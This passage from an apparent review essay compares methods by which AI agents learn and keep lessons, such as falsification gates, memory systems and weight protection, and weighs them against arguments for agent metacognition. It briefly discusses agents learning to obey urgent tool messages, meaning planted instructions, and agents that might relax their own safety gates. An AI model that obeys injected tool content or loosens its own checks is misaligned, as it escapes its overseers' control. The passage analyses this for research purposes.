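where F estimates how much earlier performance depended on each weight. Moving a weight with F = 10 by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the disruption, while the same move with F = 0.1 adds only 0.0005. Training can therefore change unimportant weights almost freely. The other three experiments leave the weights alone and use rules instead, such as merging similar skills before deleting any.

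The study's best-known figures come from agents with GPT-5.1 that were tested on simple customer-service tasks after adapting to harder tasks. They scored 41.8% after ordinary learning and 52.8% after protected learning. The 11-point gap is the difference between the two methods, not how much the agents forgot. The memory experiment compared accuracy before and after learning. Average accuracy on earlier kinds of mathematics problem fell from 83.9% to 81.6% after ordinary learning on new kinds, but only to 83.3% with protection. In the experiment with weights, which used two small models, protection improved final scores by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

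Such protection could also preserve a rule that has become false, since the more successes a note had in the memory experiment, the harder it became to delete or rewrite. Yu and colleagues changed the kinds of task their agents faced, but the old answers stayed correct, so their experiments could not reveal this problem.

| Method | Do the weights change? | Feedback it needs | Evidence of transfer | Tested on rules that became false? |
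|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification gate | No | Automatic checks on up to 40 tasks per lesson | New tasks in the same benchmarks | No, but it withdraws lessons that start to fail |
| Hippo | No | Reference answers on WebArena, the model's own judgement on SWE-bench | Later tasks in the same benchmark, often very similar ones | No, but new lessons can replace old ones |
| HMED | No | Task scores and a state it can restore | New household tasks, with a very small lead | No |
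| Meta-TTL | No | Scores over repeated attempts | Kinds of task outside its search | No |
| Protected learning | In one of four experiments | Correct answers, task results or the agent's own checks | Mainly measures what the agent keeps | No |

### Is added machinery enough?

In all these methods, designers decide how the agent learns. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that this limits how far an agent can improve. A fixed learning loop suits the tasks and abilities its designers had in mind, but both change as the agent improves. The agent therefore needs to assess its own abilities, decide what to learn and how, and judge whether its way of learning is working.

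The falsification gate is a clear example of what they criticize. Its thresholds and numbers of tasks stay the same whether the agent is learning to book flights or to resist planted instructions, and whether its last hundred lessons were good or bad. HMED comes closer to what they want, because the agent revises its own instructions for learning and sees how earlier revisions turned out. But people designed the replay and the rule for adopting a revision, and the agent can't change either.

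That restriction has advantages. The lesson about obeying urgent tool messages raised scores on some tasks, so an agent that could relax its own gate might have kept it. Hippo also did far worse when the model could rewrite its memory freely. Liu and van der Schaar could reply that the model had never learned to manage its memory, which is the ability they want agents to develop. They also expect people and agents to share the responsibility, so the disagreement is about which checks an agent should control. None of these experiments compares a fixed gate with one the agent has learned to adjust.

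Herd (2026), in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, expects language models themselves to acquire more of the skills people use to catch their own mistakes. Herd thinks this would make models more capable and more useful for alignment work. If models do acquire these skills, some of the machinery for testing lessons might become unnecessary, because a model would notice a doubtful lesson while writing it.

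The results give this view mixed support. When a language model replaced the verifiers in the falsification gate, the share of harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 9.4%. That test used older models, though, and GPT-5.6 Sol learned useful lessons on SWE-bench from its own judgements. Even a model with better judgement would need the habit of checking to notice that a service had changed without warning, and these methods mostly supply the checks from outside the model. Only one of the experiments changed a model's weights, and it did so to preserve medical knowledge, not to teach the model to examine its own lessons.

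In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems would be more robust, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer if they had the metacognitive strategies that are part of human wisdom. These include recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, considering other perspectives and adapting to the context. People rely partly on these strategies when a problem is too uncertain, unfamiliar or ambiguous for ordinary calculation.

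Parts of the falsification gate resemble these strategies. A lesson's condition makes it sensitive to context, and the falsification tasks test for cases where the lesson is wrong. But people are only a partial model for agents, because the chess players did not notice that a familiar solution was holding their attention, and a programmed search for counterexamples does not require that awareness.

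The methods also don't cover the problems that wisdom is supposed to help with. The gate excludes any task that its verifier can't score reliably, and HMED and Meta-TTL need scores to choose between versions of their instructions. An agent that advises someone whether to accept a job may never learn whether the advice was good, and no set of 40 test tasks could show that the lesson behind it was sound.
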